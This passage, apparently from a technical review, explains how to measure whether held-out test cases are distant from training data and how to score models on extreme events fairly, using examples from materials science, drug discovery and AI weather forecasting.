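The most direct check is the distance d from each test case to its nearest training case. To judge whether d is large, the evaluator compares it with the usual spacing s, which is the average distance from a training case to the nearest other training case. A test case with d/s near 1 is no more isolated than a typical training case, while a ratio of 5 means that it lies in a gap or beyond the edge of the data. Duplicates in the training set shrink s and make every test case look remote, so the evaluator should remove them first. The evaluator can also compute the ratios for the ordinary test set, and if they are about the same as the tail's, the tail isn't distant.

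Another check measures overlap, the share of test cases in regions where training data are plentiful. The evaluator estimates the density of the training inputs, much as Antoniuk and colleagues did for target values, and picks a threshold below which a region counts as empty. A reasonable threshold is the density that 95% of the ordinary test cases exceed. This check suits a test set that mixes cases from above and below the threshold, because the evaluator can then score the two groups separately.

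The evaluator can also train a classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, then test it on inputs it wasn't trained on. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier can't tell the two sets apart, so the split is probably no harder than a random one. A high AUC shows that something separates the sets, but the difference may not matter for the task, as with the film-review sentences that Larson and Shah divided mainly by length. It also doesn't show how far apart the sets are. In the y = 2x example, the rule "x is above 80" identifies x = 81 as a test input as reliably as x = 100. In a target-tail split, a high AUC is almost guaranteed if the inputs predict the target well, because the classifier can identify which inputs have extreme targets.

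### A small example

Suppose the training inputs are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so the usual spacing is 2, and the test inputs are 5, 11 and 20.

| Test input | Distance to nearest training case | Distance ÷ usual spacing | Average distance to all training cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The input 11 is outside the training range, but it is closer to a training case than the training cases are to each other. Of the three held-out cases, only 20 is distant. The mean distance to the nearest training case is 4, twice the usual spacing, so the test set looks moderately distant even though none of the three cases is. The whole distribution of distances is therefore more informative than its mean.

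A classifier that ranks cases by size gets an AUC of 0.83, because the test input is larger than the training input in 15 of the 18 possible pairs. Yet two of the three test cases have a training case right beside them, so a high AUC does not show that the test cases are far from the training data.

Now suppose each case has a second input, which is 0 for every training case and 30 for the test case at 5. The distance from that test case to its nearest training case becomes √(1² + 30²), or about 30, so it goes from being one of the two closest test cases to being the most distant. If the evaluator records the second input in units a hundred times larger, 30 becomes 0.3 and the distance drops to 1.04.

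None of these figures measures how hard the case is to predict. If the target depends strongly on the second input, the model will probably fail, because that input never varied in the training data. If the second input is a serial number, its new value makes the case no harder. Every distance check depends on the representation, meaning the features that describe each case and their weights. An evaluator can use the features the model receives, its internal representation, or a description chosen by experts. The internal representation comes closest to what the model treats as similar, but it differs between models and changes with training.

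### New elements that turned out to be familiar

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, tested how often splits that sound hard are actually hard. They used three databases of calculated properties, with about 76,000, 146,000 and 1 million materials. In each task they withheld one group and trained on everything else. They grouped materials in six ways: by a single chemical element, by a row or column of the periodic table, and by three increasingly broad classes of crystal symmetry. After they dropped groups with fewer than 200 materials, more than 700 tasks remained.

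They mainly predicted formation energy, with models ranging from random forests and boosted trees to a graph neural network called ALIGNN and a language model that reads text descriptions of crystals. The results below are for the 146,000 materials in the Materials Project.

| Group withheld | Model | Tasks passing the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All materials containing one element | ALIGNN | 85% had an R² above 0.95 |
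| All materials containing one element | Boosted trees | 68% had an R² above 0.95 |
| All materials in one space group, the narrowest symmetry class | ALIGNN | All had an R² above 0.95, and 88% above 0.98 |

These results are good for models trained without any examples of the withheld element bonding with anything, but an "easy" task can still be much harder than a random split. ALIGNN had an R² of 0.996 on a random split, which leaves 0.4% of the variation unexplained. A task with an R² of 0.95 leaves 5% unexplained, about twelve times as much.

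A test that withholds one symmetry class is easy because many near-copies of the withheld crystals remain in training under a different label. For example, a slight stretch turns a cubic crystal into a tetragonal one. To keep such near-copies out of training, Li and colleagues then grouped crystals by overall resemblance to known structural types. ALIGNN still had an R² above 0.95 on all but one of the types they tried.

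The hard tasks were mostly those that withheld hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen. Neither the number of training materials nor any single property of the elements explained this. A further analysis traced the errors to chemical composition more than to crystal structure. ALIGNN's predictions for hydrogen compounds were consistently too high, but their correlation with the true energies was 0.7. For oxygen compounds, the correlation was 0.9. A chemist could still use such predictions to decide which materials to examine first.

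To find out why most tasks were easy, Li and colleagues checked how much the test materials overlapped with the training materials. They took ALIGNN's internal representation of each material, compressed it to two coordinates with UMAP, and estimated the density of training materials around each test material. For the boosted trees, they used the input features instead.

| Materials withheld | Share of them in well-covered regions |
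|---|---|
| Containing any element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
| Containing five or more different elements | 92% |
| Containing magnesium | 76% |
| Containing oxygen | 13% |
| Containing hydrogen | 13% |

The check also separated easy from hard cases within a task. R² was close to zero for the oxygen compounds outside the well-covered regions and above 0.9 for the few inside. Coverage was less closely related to error for individual materials, and some in sparse regions had small errors.

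The second row of the table is relevant to a dispute about large models. In 2023, Merchant and colleagues claimed that the ability to make accurate predictions for materials with five or more elements, after training on simpler ones, emerges with scale. Li and colleagues object that nearly all these materials fall within the region the training data covers. In their experiments, the error on these materials fell smoothly as the training set grew and was lower than the error on a random test set.

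More data did not help on the truly distant tasks. Increasing a fluorine-free training set from 100 materials to 100,000 raised the error on fluorine compounds, although the error on a random test set kept falling. In the largest database, increasing a hydrogen-free training set from 10,000 materials to 1 million multiplied the error on hydrogen compounds by five. The errors had centred on zero with the smaller training set. The model trained on the larger set had learned the patterns of hydrogen-free materials more firmly and applied them to hydrogen compounds, where they don't hold.

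Longer training had a similar effect. For boosted trees tested on fluorine compounds, the error fell for the first 20 rounds of training and then rose steadily. The error on familiar materials continued to fall, so a developer who watched only a random validation set would have kept training.

How the models represent elements helps explain both their successes and their failures. Most of them describe an element by properties such as its electronegativity and its position in the periodic table, so a new element falls between known ones. The language model, which treats each element's symbol as a separate word, did worst on most of the withheld elements despite good scores on the random split. A small data set can be enough if the elements are described suitably. Boosted trees trained on about 1,200 structures made from six neighbouring metals, chromium to copper, predicted a withheld metal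 with an R² of 0.87 to 0.93, compared with 0.93 on a random split.

The overlap figures cover only selected tasks out of the 700, and they depend on a two-dimensional compression and a fixed density threshold. For ALIGNN, they are also computed from the representation of the network under test. If that representation does not capture what is unusual about a material, the material could fall in a well-covered region even though the network predicts it badly. Repeating the check with a second representation that does not come from the model would guard against this.

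### Splits that are closer to random than they look

Drug researchers make similar assumptions about scaffold and UMAP splits. Reimer, Do and Green (2026), in *Chemical space separation*, checked these assumptions on eight data sets from MoleculeNet, a widely used public collection. Their measure, cross-split overlap, is the average similarity over every pair of one training and one test molecule. If N is the training set, M the test set and S(a, b) the number of substructures two molecules share divided by the number found in either, then

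overlap = (1 / |N||M|) Σ Σ S(a, b), summed over all a in N and b in M.

They argue that researchers should not judge how hard a split is by how badly a model does on it. By that standard no model could generalize well, because a good score would show that the split was easy. Overlap avoids this problem because it can be measured without a model.

The study used five random, five scaffold and five UMAP splits of each data set. On three of the eight data sets, the overlap did not differ significantly between the three methods. On two others, only the scaffold splits had less overlap than the random ones. On the remaining three, both the scaffold and UMAP splits had less overlap than the random ones.

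Scaffold splits did little to make the held-out molecules more distant where most scaffolds had only one or two molecules. If every molecule has its own scaffold, dividing the data by scaffold is the same as dividing it at random. Across the eight data sets, the average number of molecules per scaffold had a rank correlation of −0.88 with the overlap. An evaluator can calculate this average in minutes before deciding whether to use a scaffold split.

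The scores of the neural network Chemprop are less clear. It did significantly worse under UMAP splits than under random splits on five data sets. Under scaffold splits it did worse on four and better on one. Three of the five declines under UMAP were on data sets where those splits had not significantly reduced the overlap. Chemprop's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.77 for predicting whether molecules cross the blood-brain barrier and from 0.84 to 0.74 for predicting toxicity, and its typical error for a measure of how readily molecules dissolve in fat rose from 0.53 to 0.63.

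So cross-split overlap misses something, probably because it averages over all pairs. Suppose a test molecule has one exact copy among 1,000 training molecules and a similarity of 0.1 to the other 999. Its average similarity is 0.1009, compared with 0.1000 without the copy. The copy makes the molecule easy but barely changes the average, whereas the distance to the nearest training molecule would be zero. Guo and colleagues used that distance when they found that UMAP splits were much more distant than random ones, though on different molecules.

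Reimer and colleagues also report that none of the older, simpler models did significantly worse under scaffold or UMAP splits, but their test could hardly have found a significant difference. With five scores on each side, the smallest p-value it can produce is 2/252, or about 0.008, and correcting for 34 comparisons raises that to 0.27. On one data set, the random forest's AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.59 under UMAP splits, and even this drop was not significant.

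Reimer and colleagues recommend replacing the single split with a series of splits that overlap less and less, using SPECTRA, a method other researchers developed for DNA and protein sequences. The algorithm treats each molecule as a point in a network and links any two whose similarity exceeds a threshold. The evaluator then raises a setting from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. At each step, the algorithm removes more of the linked molecules and divides the rest into 80% for training and 20% for testing, so the two sets grow less alike. Training a model on every split gives a curve of performance against overlap, and the area under that curve can serve as a summary score.

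On these curves, the random, scaffold and UMAP splits all corresponded to settings between 0 and about 0.2, so the usual splits left most of the range of difficulty untested. On all eight data sets, Chemprop's predictions got worse as the overlap fell.

Part of that decline may come from a shortage of data, because SPECTRA makes the sets less alike by discarding molecules. At the highest settings, some splits had fewer than two molecules left for validation. An evaluator could separate the effect of lost data from that of dissimilarity by training the model on random samples of the same reduced sizes and plotting the results beside the original curve.

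### Removing the strongest storms

Weather forecasting allows a more controlled test of distance, because researchers can remove a kind of event from the training data for one part of the world and leave it in for another. AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather, and forecast by repeatedly predicting the state of the whole atmosphere a few hours ahead. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such a model can forecast a Category 5 cyclone, the strongest kind, after training only on weak ones.

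They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. From the data for 1979 to 2015, they removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly corresponds to Categories 3 to 5. This removed a quarter of the data. For comparison, they made a training set that lacked a random quarter but kept all the strong storms, and two more that each lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin. They trained the model FourCastNet from scratch five times on each training set and on the full data, for 25 models in all. Each model took about a week to train on four high-end processors.

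They tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa.

| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Captured the strengthening fairly well, but made the storms somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, with no strong storms in it | About the same |
| Strong storms worldwide | Strengthening nearly stopped at about the training limit, and pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
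| Strong storms in the western Pacific | Strengthening in every storm tested there, and as good as with the full data for 3 of 13 |
| Strong storms in the North Atlantic | Strengthening in every storm tested there |

The random removal rules out the loss of data as the cause of the failure. The failure was also dangerous. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, every forecast from the models trained without strong storms began with the hurricane weakening, and none brought the pressure below 980 hPa within five days. When the forecasts started from a storm already stronger than any in training, the models predicted that it would weaken.

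The models trained without any strong tropical storms were as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones, and the paths of the strong storms. An evaluator who checked only these standard scores, or tested the models on randomly chosen days, would have found nothing wrong.

A simple distance check could also have missed the problem. Pressures below 988 hPa are common outside the tropics, where a different kind of storm produces them, and the models had trained on many of those storms. The Category 5 storms would have looked familiar to an evaluator who checked only the worldwide range of pressure. But strong winds accompany low pressure much more closely in tropical cyclones than in other storms, so an evaluator can tell the two kinds apart by checking pressure and wind together.

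The one-basin results show the opposite mistake. Someone who checked only the Atlantic record would have thought a Category 5 storm was far beyond the training data, but the model could draw on Pacific storms, which work the same way. The transfer was incomplete, and Sun and colleagues suggest this may be because the models had fewer strong storms to learn from. The western Pacific accounts for about 51% of the strong storms removed worldwide, and the North Atlantic for only about 9%.

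FourCastNet is an early model, chosen partly because it takes little compute to train, and the experiment covers only one kind of extreme weather. More recent models do better on cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them on 178 storms. One of the three, FGN, predicted paths better than a leading physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms retained from 2025. *Beyond the record* (2026) disputes the view that AI models generally fail beyond historical extremes. But neither paper removes strong storms from the training data and retrains, so the FourCastNet experiment remains the clearest evidence on whether models can learn to predict strong cyclones from weak ones.

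### A record in Dubai but not elsewhere

The same issue came up with a real storm in April 2024. Dubai's airport received 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. In ERA5, which averages over large areas, the peak around the city was 60 mm in 12 hours, while the highest value there in the training data was 33 mm.

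Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast Dubai's storm five days ahead, with more than 50 mm of rain in the right place and close to the right time. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) searched the training data between 20 and 50 degrees north for storms with the same kind of weather pattern, and found many that had dropped as much rain or more. They call learning from comparable storms elsewhere translocation. They did not count the forecast as extrapolation, a term they reserve for learning from weaker storms. Under a target-tail split of Dubai's rainfall, the same forecast would count as a striking success at extrapolation.

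Retraining GraphCast without those storms would have been the decisive test, but it would have taken too much computation. Instead, the researchers traced which parts of the input influenced the rainfall forecast for Dubai and found that these covered much of the globe. They acknowledge that this does not prove the model learned from distant storms. Fine-tuning the models on altered training data further supported translocation.

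They also looked for extrapolation in five very heavy rainstorms of the same type from 2020 to 2023, with peaks of 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, below the training maximum of 126 mm. GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60 mm. It did well on an event far beyond the local record but badly on events within the global record, the reverse of what one would expect from the local training range.

Blurring, as well as rarity, lowered the forecasts. These models tend to smooth out fine detail, which flattens the peaks of heavy rain. A third model, FuXi, forecast only about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead, when its output was sharper. Since 44 mm is well above the local training maximum, the lack of a local precedent can't explain the low earlier forecast. An evaluator who sees flattened predictions in a tail should check whether the model also flattens ordinary peaks.

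The Dubai storm also shows why an evaluator should check inputs in combination. The wind and humidity were each high for the area but not unprecedented, yet together they carried far more moisture north than in any earlier storm on record there. Checking one variable at a time would have missed this. The combination did have precedents elsewhere in the northern band. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) also distinguishes a record for one place from a record for the whole training set.

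### A generator trained without the worst storms

One recent experiment seems to contradict the cyclone result. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) built StormGen, which takes the opening hours of a storm and generates many possible continuations of the rainfall. Flood planners could use these where the record contains too few severe storms. They used ten years of hourly rainfall maps for southeast Texas as data for the experiment.

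Tsao and colleagues drew a boundary around the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, and removed all 96 storm windows beyond it, including Hurricane Harvey of 2017. For each window they generated 32 continuations from the opening rainfall. In a typical case, 34.4% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and true peak. This share did not fall systematically for more severe storms.

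For Harvey, StormGen generated 64 continuations from a single hour of rain. Their median rainfall over two Houston watersheds in the next 24 hours was 268 mm, about 60% more than the 168 mm in the reference data. StormGen easily produced a storm of Harvey's size, but it typically produced too much rain.

FourCastNet had to predict that a storm would become extreme, whereas the researchers ran StormGen with an extreme-storm setting that they had defined from the training data. StormGen had no information about the particular storm's duration or intensity, but the setting removed much of the difficulty that FourCastNet failed to overcome. A generator that produces many long, intense storms will also match some real ones by chance, so the 34.4% would be more informative if compared with the figure for a generator that ignored the opening rainfall.

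The boundary does not establish how distant the withheld storms were from the training data. Because it applies to combinations of duration and peak, the training data could still include very long storms with moderate peaks and short storms with very high ones, and StormGen may have needed only to combine the two. In a separate part of the study, Tsao and colleagues measured nearest distances to check whether StormGen was copying. They found that it was not, because its storms lay about as far from their nearest training examples as real held-out storms did. The same measurement on the 96 withheld windows, compared with the usual spacing of the training storms, would show how far beyond its training data StormGen had to extrapolate.

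## Scoring the tail without penalising good predictors

The simplest way to score a held-out tail is to average the errors over it. This works when the inputs determine the target almost exactly. When the target is noisy, it penalises good predictors if the test cases were chosen by their true values, which is called outcome selection. Some of those values are extreme partly by luck, which even a good predictor cannot foresee. For the same reason, students who come top in one exam tend to do slightly worse in the next.

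### How an ideal predictor falls short

The target is Y = m + e, where m is the true average outcome for the input and e is noise that cannot be predicted from the input. The noise may be measurement error or the effect of something nobody recorded. An ideal predictor outputs m.

Suppose Y has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the inputs explain 80% of the variance, so m has variance 0.8 and e has variance 0.2. Over all cases, the ideal predictor's errors average zero. Its mean squared error is 0.2 and its R² is 0.8, and no predictor using the same inputs can do better.

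Now the evaluator withholds the top tenth, which is every case with Y above 1.28.

- The average outcome in this tail is 1.755, which is the height of the normal curve at the cut (0.1755) divided by 0.1.
- Among cases with a given outcome y, m averages 0.8y and luck supplies the other 0.2y. The ideal predictor's average output in the tail is therefore 0.8 × 1.755 = 1.404, which is too low by 0.35.
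- At outcome y, its mean squared error is (0.2y)² + 0.16. The second term, 0.8 × 0.2, is the amount by which m still varies among cases with the same outcome. Since y² averages 3.249 in the tail, the overall figure is 0.04 × 3.249 + 0.16 = 0.290.
- The variance of Y within the tail is 3.249 − 1.755² = 0.169.

Even the best possible predictor therefore has an R² of 1 − 0.290/0.169 = −0.71 within the tail, although a negative R² usually suggests that a model is worse than useless. R² is negative here because the predictor is compared with a constant of 1.755, the tail's own mean, which nobody could know without seeing the held-out outcomes. R² is 1 − 0.290/3.249 = 0.91 if the comparison uses the overall mean of 0 instead. Evaluators who report R² on a tail need to state which mean they used.

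Correlation is also lower in the tail, though the drop is smaller. The ideal predictor's output has a correlation of 0.89 with the outcome over all cases and 0.64 within the tail, because the true values there span a narrower range while the noise remains. This may explain some of the low rank correlations that Gelman and colleagues found for improved proteins.

Cutting on an input avoids the problem, because the noise plays no part in deciding which cases go into the test set.

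### What the cut does to training

The same cut also distorts the training data. When inputs have a true average outcome of exactly 1.28, the value at the cut, half of their cases have positive noise and go into the tail. The training set keeps only the half with negative noise, which averages −√(2 × 0.2/π) = −0.36. A learner with unlimited data and complete flexibility would therefore learn a value 0.36 too low for these inputs.

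The distortion begins below the cut and grows beyond it. Where the true average is 0.83, the training data average 0.71, and where it is 1.73, they average only 1.05, because the only such cases left in training are those that noise pushed well below their true average. A plot of the model's predictions would therefore level off near the cut even if the true relationship continued in a straight line, so flattened predictions on a noisy target are weak evidence that a model cannot extrapolate.

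This learner falls short by about 0.84 on average over the tail. Of that, 0.35 comes from how the test cases were selected and 0.49 from the training data.

Both effects shrink as the inputs explain more of the target.

| Variance explained by the inputs | Ideal predictor's average shortfall in the top tenth | Ideal predictor's R² within the top tenth | Shortfall taught at the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
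| 50% | 0.88 | −5.28 | 0.56 |
| 80% | 0.35 | −0.71 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.08 |

Computed molecular properties, such as those in BOOM, should fall near the bottom of the table for a model that receives the full arrangement of the atoms, because a calculation gives the same answer each time. For a model that receives less, the missing details can act as noise. Laboratory measurements, medical outcomes and weather several days ahead can be much noisier. The harm to training shrinks more slowly than the harm to the test. A rise from 80% to 99% divides the test shortfall by 20 but the training shortfall by only about 4.5.

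### The forecaster's dilemma

Outcome selection can also make a bad predictor look better than a good one. In the normal example, a system that outputs 1.755 for every input has a squared error of 0.169 on the top tenth, below the ideal predictor's 0.290. Over all cases, the constant system's error is 4.08, twenty times the ideal predictor's.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. They write that if people judge forecasters only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". They cite the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over it, though the country's supreme court later acquitted the scientists.

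They demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes, a third of whose variance was predictable. An ideal forecaster always gave the true average, while a deliberately misguided "extremist" added 2.5 to it. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On the top 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, at 1.61 compared with 2.12. When the researchers made the outcomes more predictable, the ideal forecaster had the lower error on the extremes as well.

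Selecting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome is safer for checking a single forecaster. If a forecaster predicts 30 mm of rain on a hundred occasions, rainfall on those occasions should average 30 mm. Comparing two forecasters this way is harder, as *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) shows with two rival rainfall systems. If an agency scores only hours when at least one system predicts at least 20 mm, either system's developers can raise a forecast to exactly 20 whenever they expect to beat their rival in that hour. If the agency scores only hours when system A predicts at least 20 mm, A's developers can avoid the comparison by keeping every forecast below 20.

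### Scores that count false alarms

A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected result by reporting what they believe. The Brier score, (p − o)², is a proper score for the probability of an event, where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a heat record has a 20% chance of being broken. A forecaster who says 20% can expect a penalty of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16, while one who says 50% gets 0.25. If the evaluator counts only the days when the record is broken, the honest forecaster gets 0.64 and someone who always says 100% gets a perfect 0.

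The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends this to a forecast of a whole range of outcomes. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, and y is the actual outcome, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. This adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold z. To emphasise extremes, the evaluator adds up only those above a chosen threshold t. The result is the threshold-weighted CRPS, which remains proper because the evaluator still scores every case. A forecaster who gives a high probability to values above t pays for it on each ordinary day. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, this score restored the right order, with 0.018 for the ideal forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist.

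Many models output a single number instead of probabilities. For these, Taggart derives a threshold-weighted version of the squared error. With prediction x, outcome y and threshold a, it is

S(x, y) = (y − a)²·1{y ≥ a} − (x − a)²·1{x ≥ a} − 2(y − x)(x − a)·1{x ≥ a}.

The formula behaves more simply than it looks. Take a threshold of 40°C.

| Prediction | Outcome | Ordinary squared error | Threshold-weighted squared error |
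|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 43 | 1 | 1 |
| 38 | 43 | 25 | 9, counting only the part of the miss above 40 |
| 42 | 38 | 16 | 12, the penalty for a false alarm |
| 38 | 35 | 9 | 0, because neither value reaches 40 |

Applying this score to the normal example, with the threshold at the top-tenth cut, puts the predictors back in a sensible order.

| Predictor | Squared error, top tenth only | Squared error, all cases | Threshold-weighted squared error, all cases |
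|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.290 | 0.20 | 0.018 |
| Ideal plus 0.35 | 0.167 | 0.32 | 0.033 |
| Always 1.755 | 0.169 | 4.08 | 1.48 |
| Always 0 | 3.249 | 1.00 | 0.039 |

The weighted score can also reveal strengths that an ordinary average hides. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) mentions a comparison in which the score showed that meteorologists predicted temperature extremes better than automated guidance did.

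However, weighting a score towards extremes does not add evidence when extremes are few. Lerch and colleagues simulated tests of whether one forecast was significantly better than another. Tests using an ordinary logarithmic score, which is based on the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome, detected the better forecast about as reliably as tests using weighted scores. An evaluator should therefore report an ordinary score as well.

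### The dispute over record-breaking weather

In 2026 these choices became the subject of a dispute about whether AI can forecast unprecedented weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 to find the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed for each month in each land grid cell. They counted any 2020 value beyond these limits as a record. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can set records in many neighbouring cells.

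Over all cases in 2020, the AI models generally had smaller errors than HRES. On record-breaking events, HRES did better at almost every lead time (how far ahead a forecast is made), especially in the first few days. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they have a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, said in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

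The researchers knew about the forecaster's dilemma, so they also reported errors over all cases and measured false alarms as well as misses. They also compared HRES with the operational version of GraphCast on cases where both forecasts exceeded the old record, and HRES still performed better.

Outcome selection weakens the argument for a cap. GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, which pushes a model towards the average of all possible outcomes, so its training target is the ideal predictor described above. Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained to minimise absolute error, which pushes a model towards the median outcome. The median and the average are the same in the normal example, where the ideal predictor falls short by 0.35 on the top tenth and by 0.53 on the top hundredth, even without a cap. *Beyond the record*, by Van Velthoven and colleagues, proves more generally that,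 for a given forecast situation, raising the threshold never reduces an ideal predictor's average shortfall.

Selection does not explain HRES's better results as easily. HRES computes a single possible future instead of an average. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this favours HRES on records because its forecasts do not shrink towards the mean. But in the normal example, a forecaster who draws one outcome at random from the correct distribution has the same average shortfall on the top tenth, 0.35, as one who forecasts the mean, and a larger squared error, 0.49.

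Wessel and colleagues also found that in more than 80% of record cases, HRES was above the average of the European Centre's ensemble, a set of slightly different runs of its physics model. A random draw from the ensemble would be above that average about half the time. HRES must therefore either run warmer than the ensemble in these situations or contain information that the ensemble average lacks.

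### Which data count as the truth

Part of the answer is the data used as the truth. No thermometer measures the average temperature of a grid cell, so researchers rely on reconstructions. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice. They judged the AI models against ERA5, the models' training data, and HRES against the European Centre's operational analysis, its starting point for forecasts. *Beyond the record* repeats the comparison on a coarser grid, with every model judged against the same data. The table gives typical errors in two-day forecasts of the 2020 records identified using ERA5.

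| Records | Data used as the truth | HRES | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | ERA5 | 2.27 K | 1.42 K |
| Heat | Operational analysis | 0.87 K | 1.40 K |
| Wind | ERA5 | 1.35 m/s | 1.59 m/s |
| Wind | Operational analysis | 1.16 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

For heat, the model closer to the reference data scores better. The usual practice compares GraphCast's 1.42 with HRES's 0.87, which mixes the two references. Zhang and colleagues also scored all the models against the operational analysis, and HRES did best there too, which is consistent with the second row of the table. For wind, HRES scores better under both references, so that part of their finding is better supported.

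The wind results also depend on how much false alarms matter. Judged against ERA5, HRES predicted 43% of the wind records and GraphCast 22%. But only 25% of HRES's predicted wind records occurred, compared with 62% of GraphCast's.

In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the information in a forecast from its scaling. For each location, they converted every model's single-number forecasts into probabilities by the same method, which uses only the order of the forecasts. If a model predicts 36°C whenever 40°C is likely, the conversion corrects for that. They applied the threshold-weighted CRPS to all cases in 2020. On records for each month, GraphCast scored better than HRES for every variable and lead time they tested, including rain and wind.

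This measures a forecast's potential, because the researchers fitted the conversion to outcomes from the same year they scored. In a separate test, they fitted the conversion for Pangu-Weather and HRES on 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020. The ranking stayed mostly the same for the most extreme 1% at either end, but at more extreme thresholds both models generally fell further short of their potential.

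Biegert and colleagues also summarise a parallel test on records from 2022, in which HRES and three AI models started from the same data and were scored against the same ground truth. HRES scored best when the researchers counted only observed records. Under the threshold-weighted squared error, it was the worst model at longer lead times. After the conversion to probabilities, it was best only at short lead times. The AI models' errors came mainly from missed records, while HRES's came mainly from false alarms.

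### Probabilistic forecasts of heat records

Weather services usually issue probabilities based on an ensemble. Two papers from October 2026 compare AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics ensemble and score all cases, whether or not a record was broken.

Wessel and colleagues tested two AI systems on forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. The systems were WeatherNext 2, also called FGN, and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast. They fixed the thresholds in advance from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017 and used the operational analysis as the truth. They also included a simple baseline that uses the physics ensemble's errors in 2018 and 2019 to correct its average and spread at each location.

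| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every run in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | (reference) | 39–45% |
| Physics ensemble with simple correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The threshold-weighted CRPS gave similar improvements. The simple correction achieved more than half of WeatherNext 2's gain in Brier score, so much of the physics ensemble's weakness came from poor adjustment to local conditions. The corrected ensemble does as well as the AI systems in the last column, which counts only records that occurred. However, it raised too many false alarms. Only 72% as many records occurred as it forecast, compared with between 94% and 97% for the two AI systems.

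As with the single-number forecasts, the results depended on which dataset was treated as the truth. ERA5 contained 622,799 record-breaking cases and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The physics ensemble beat both AI systems on the Brier score for records at some times of day when the forecasts were scored against ERA5. The researchers therefore scored the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records there by 10% at three days ahead and by 19% at three and a half days. This is probably the best evidence for the AI systems, since neither trained directly on the station readings.

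*Beyond the record* tested four AI ensembles on a coarser grid, also over land in 2022, and judged them mainly against ERA5. It took its records from 1979 to 2021. The table compares each ensemble's threshold-weighted CRPS with that of the physics ensemble.

| Records | Two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, all four AI systems | 18–34% better | 2–10% better |
| Cold, all four AI systems | 34–41% better | 9–17% better |
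| Wind, three AI systems | 16–19% better | Still better |
| Wind, GenCast-mini | 29% worse | Worse |

For heat, the AI systems' lead grew as the researchers raised the threshold further above the old record. When the threshold was two standard deviations of the yearly extremes above the record, the improvement in forecasts made two days ahead was 55–62%. But only 28 readings were that hot, and some may come from the same heatwave.

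Much of the gain came from days when no record fell. When the researchers set the threshold at the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement for heat came from days without a new record, and its score on the records themselves hardly changed. For the other three systems, the share was 54–58%. At the highest threshold, three of the four systems did worse than the physics ensemble on the few extreme readings that occurred, but scored better overall because they raised fewer false alarms. The physics ensemble forecast such readings about eight times as often as they happened.

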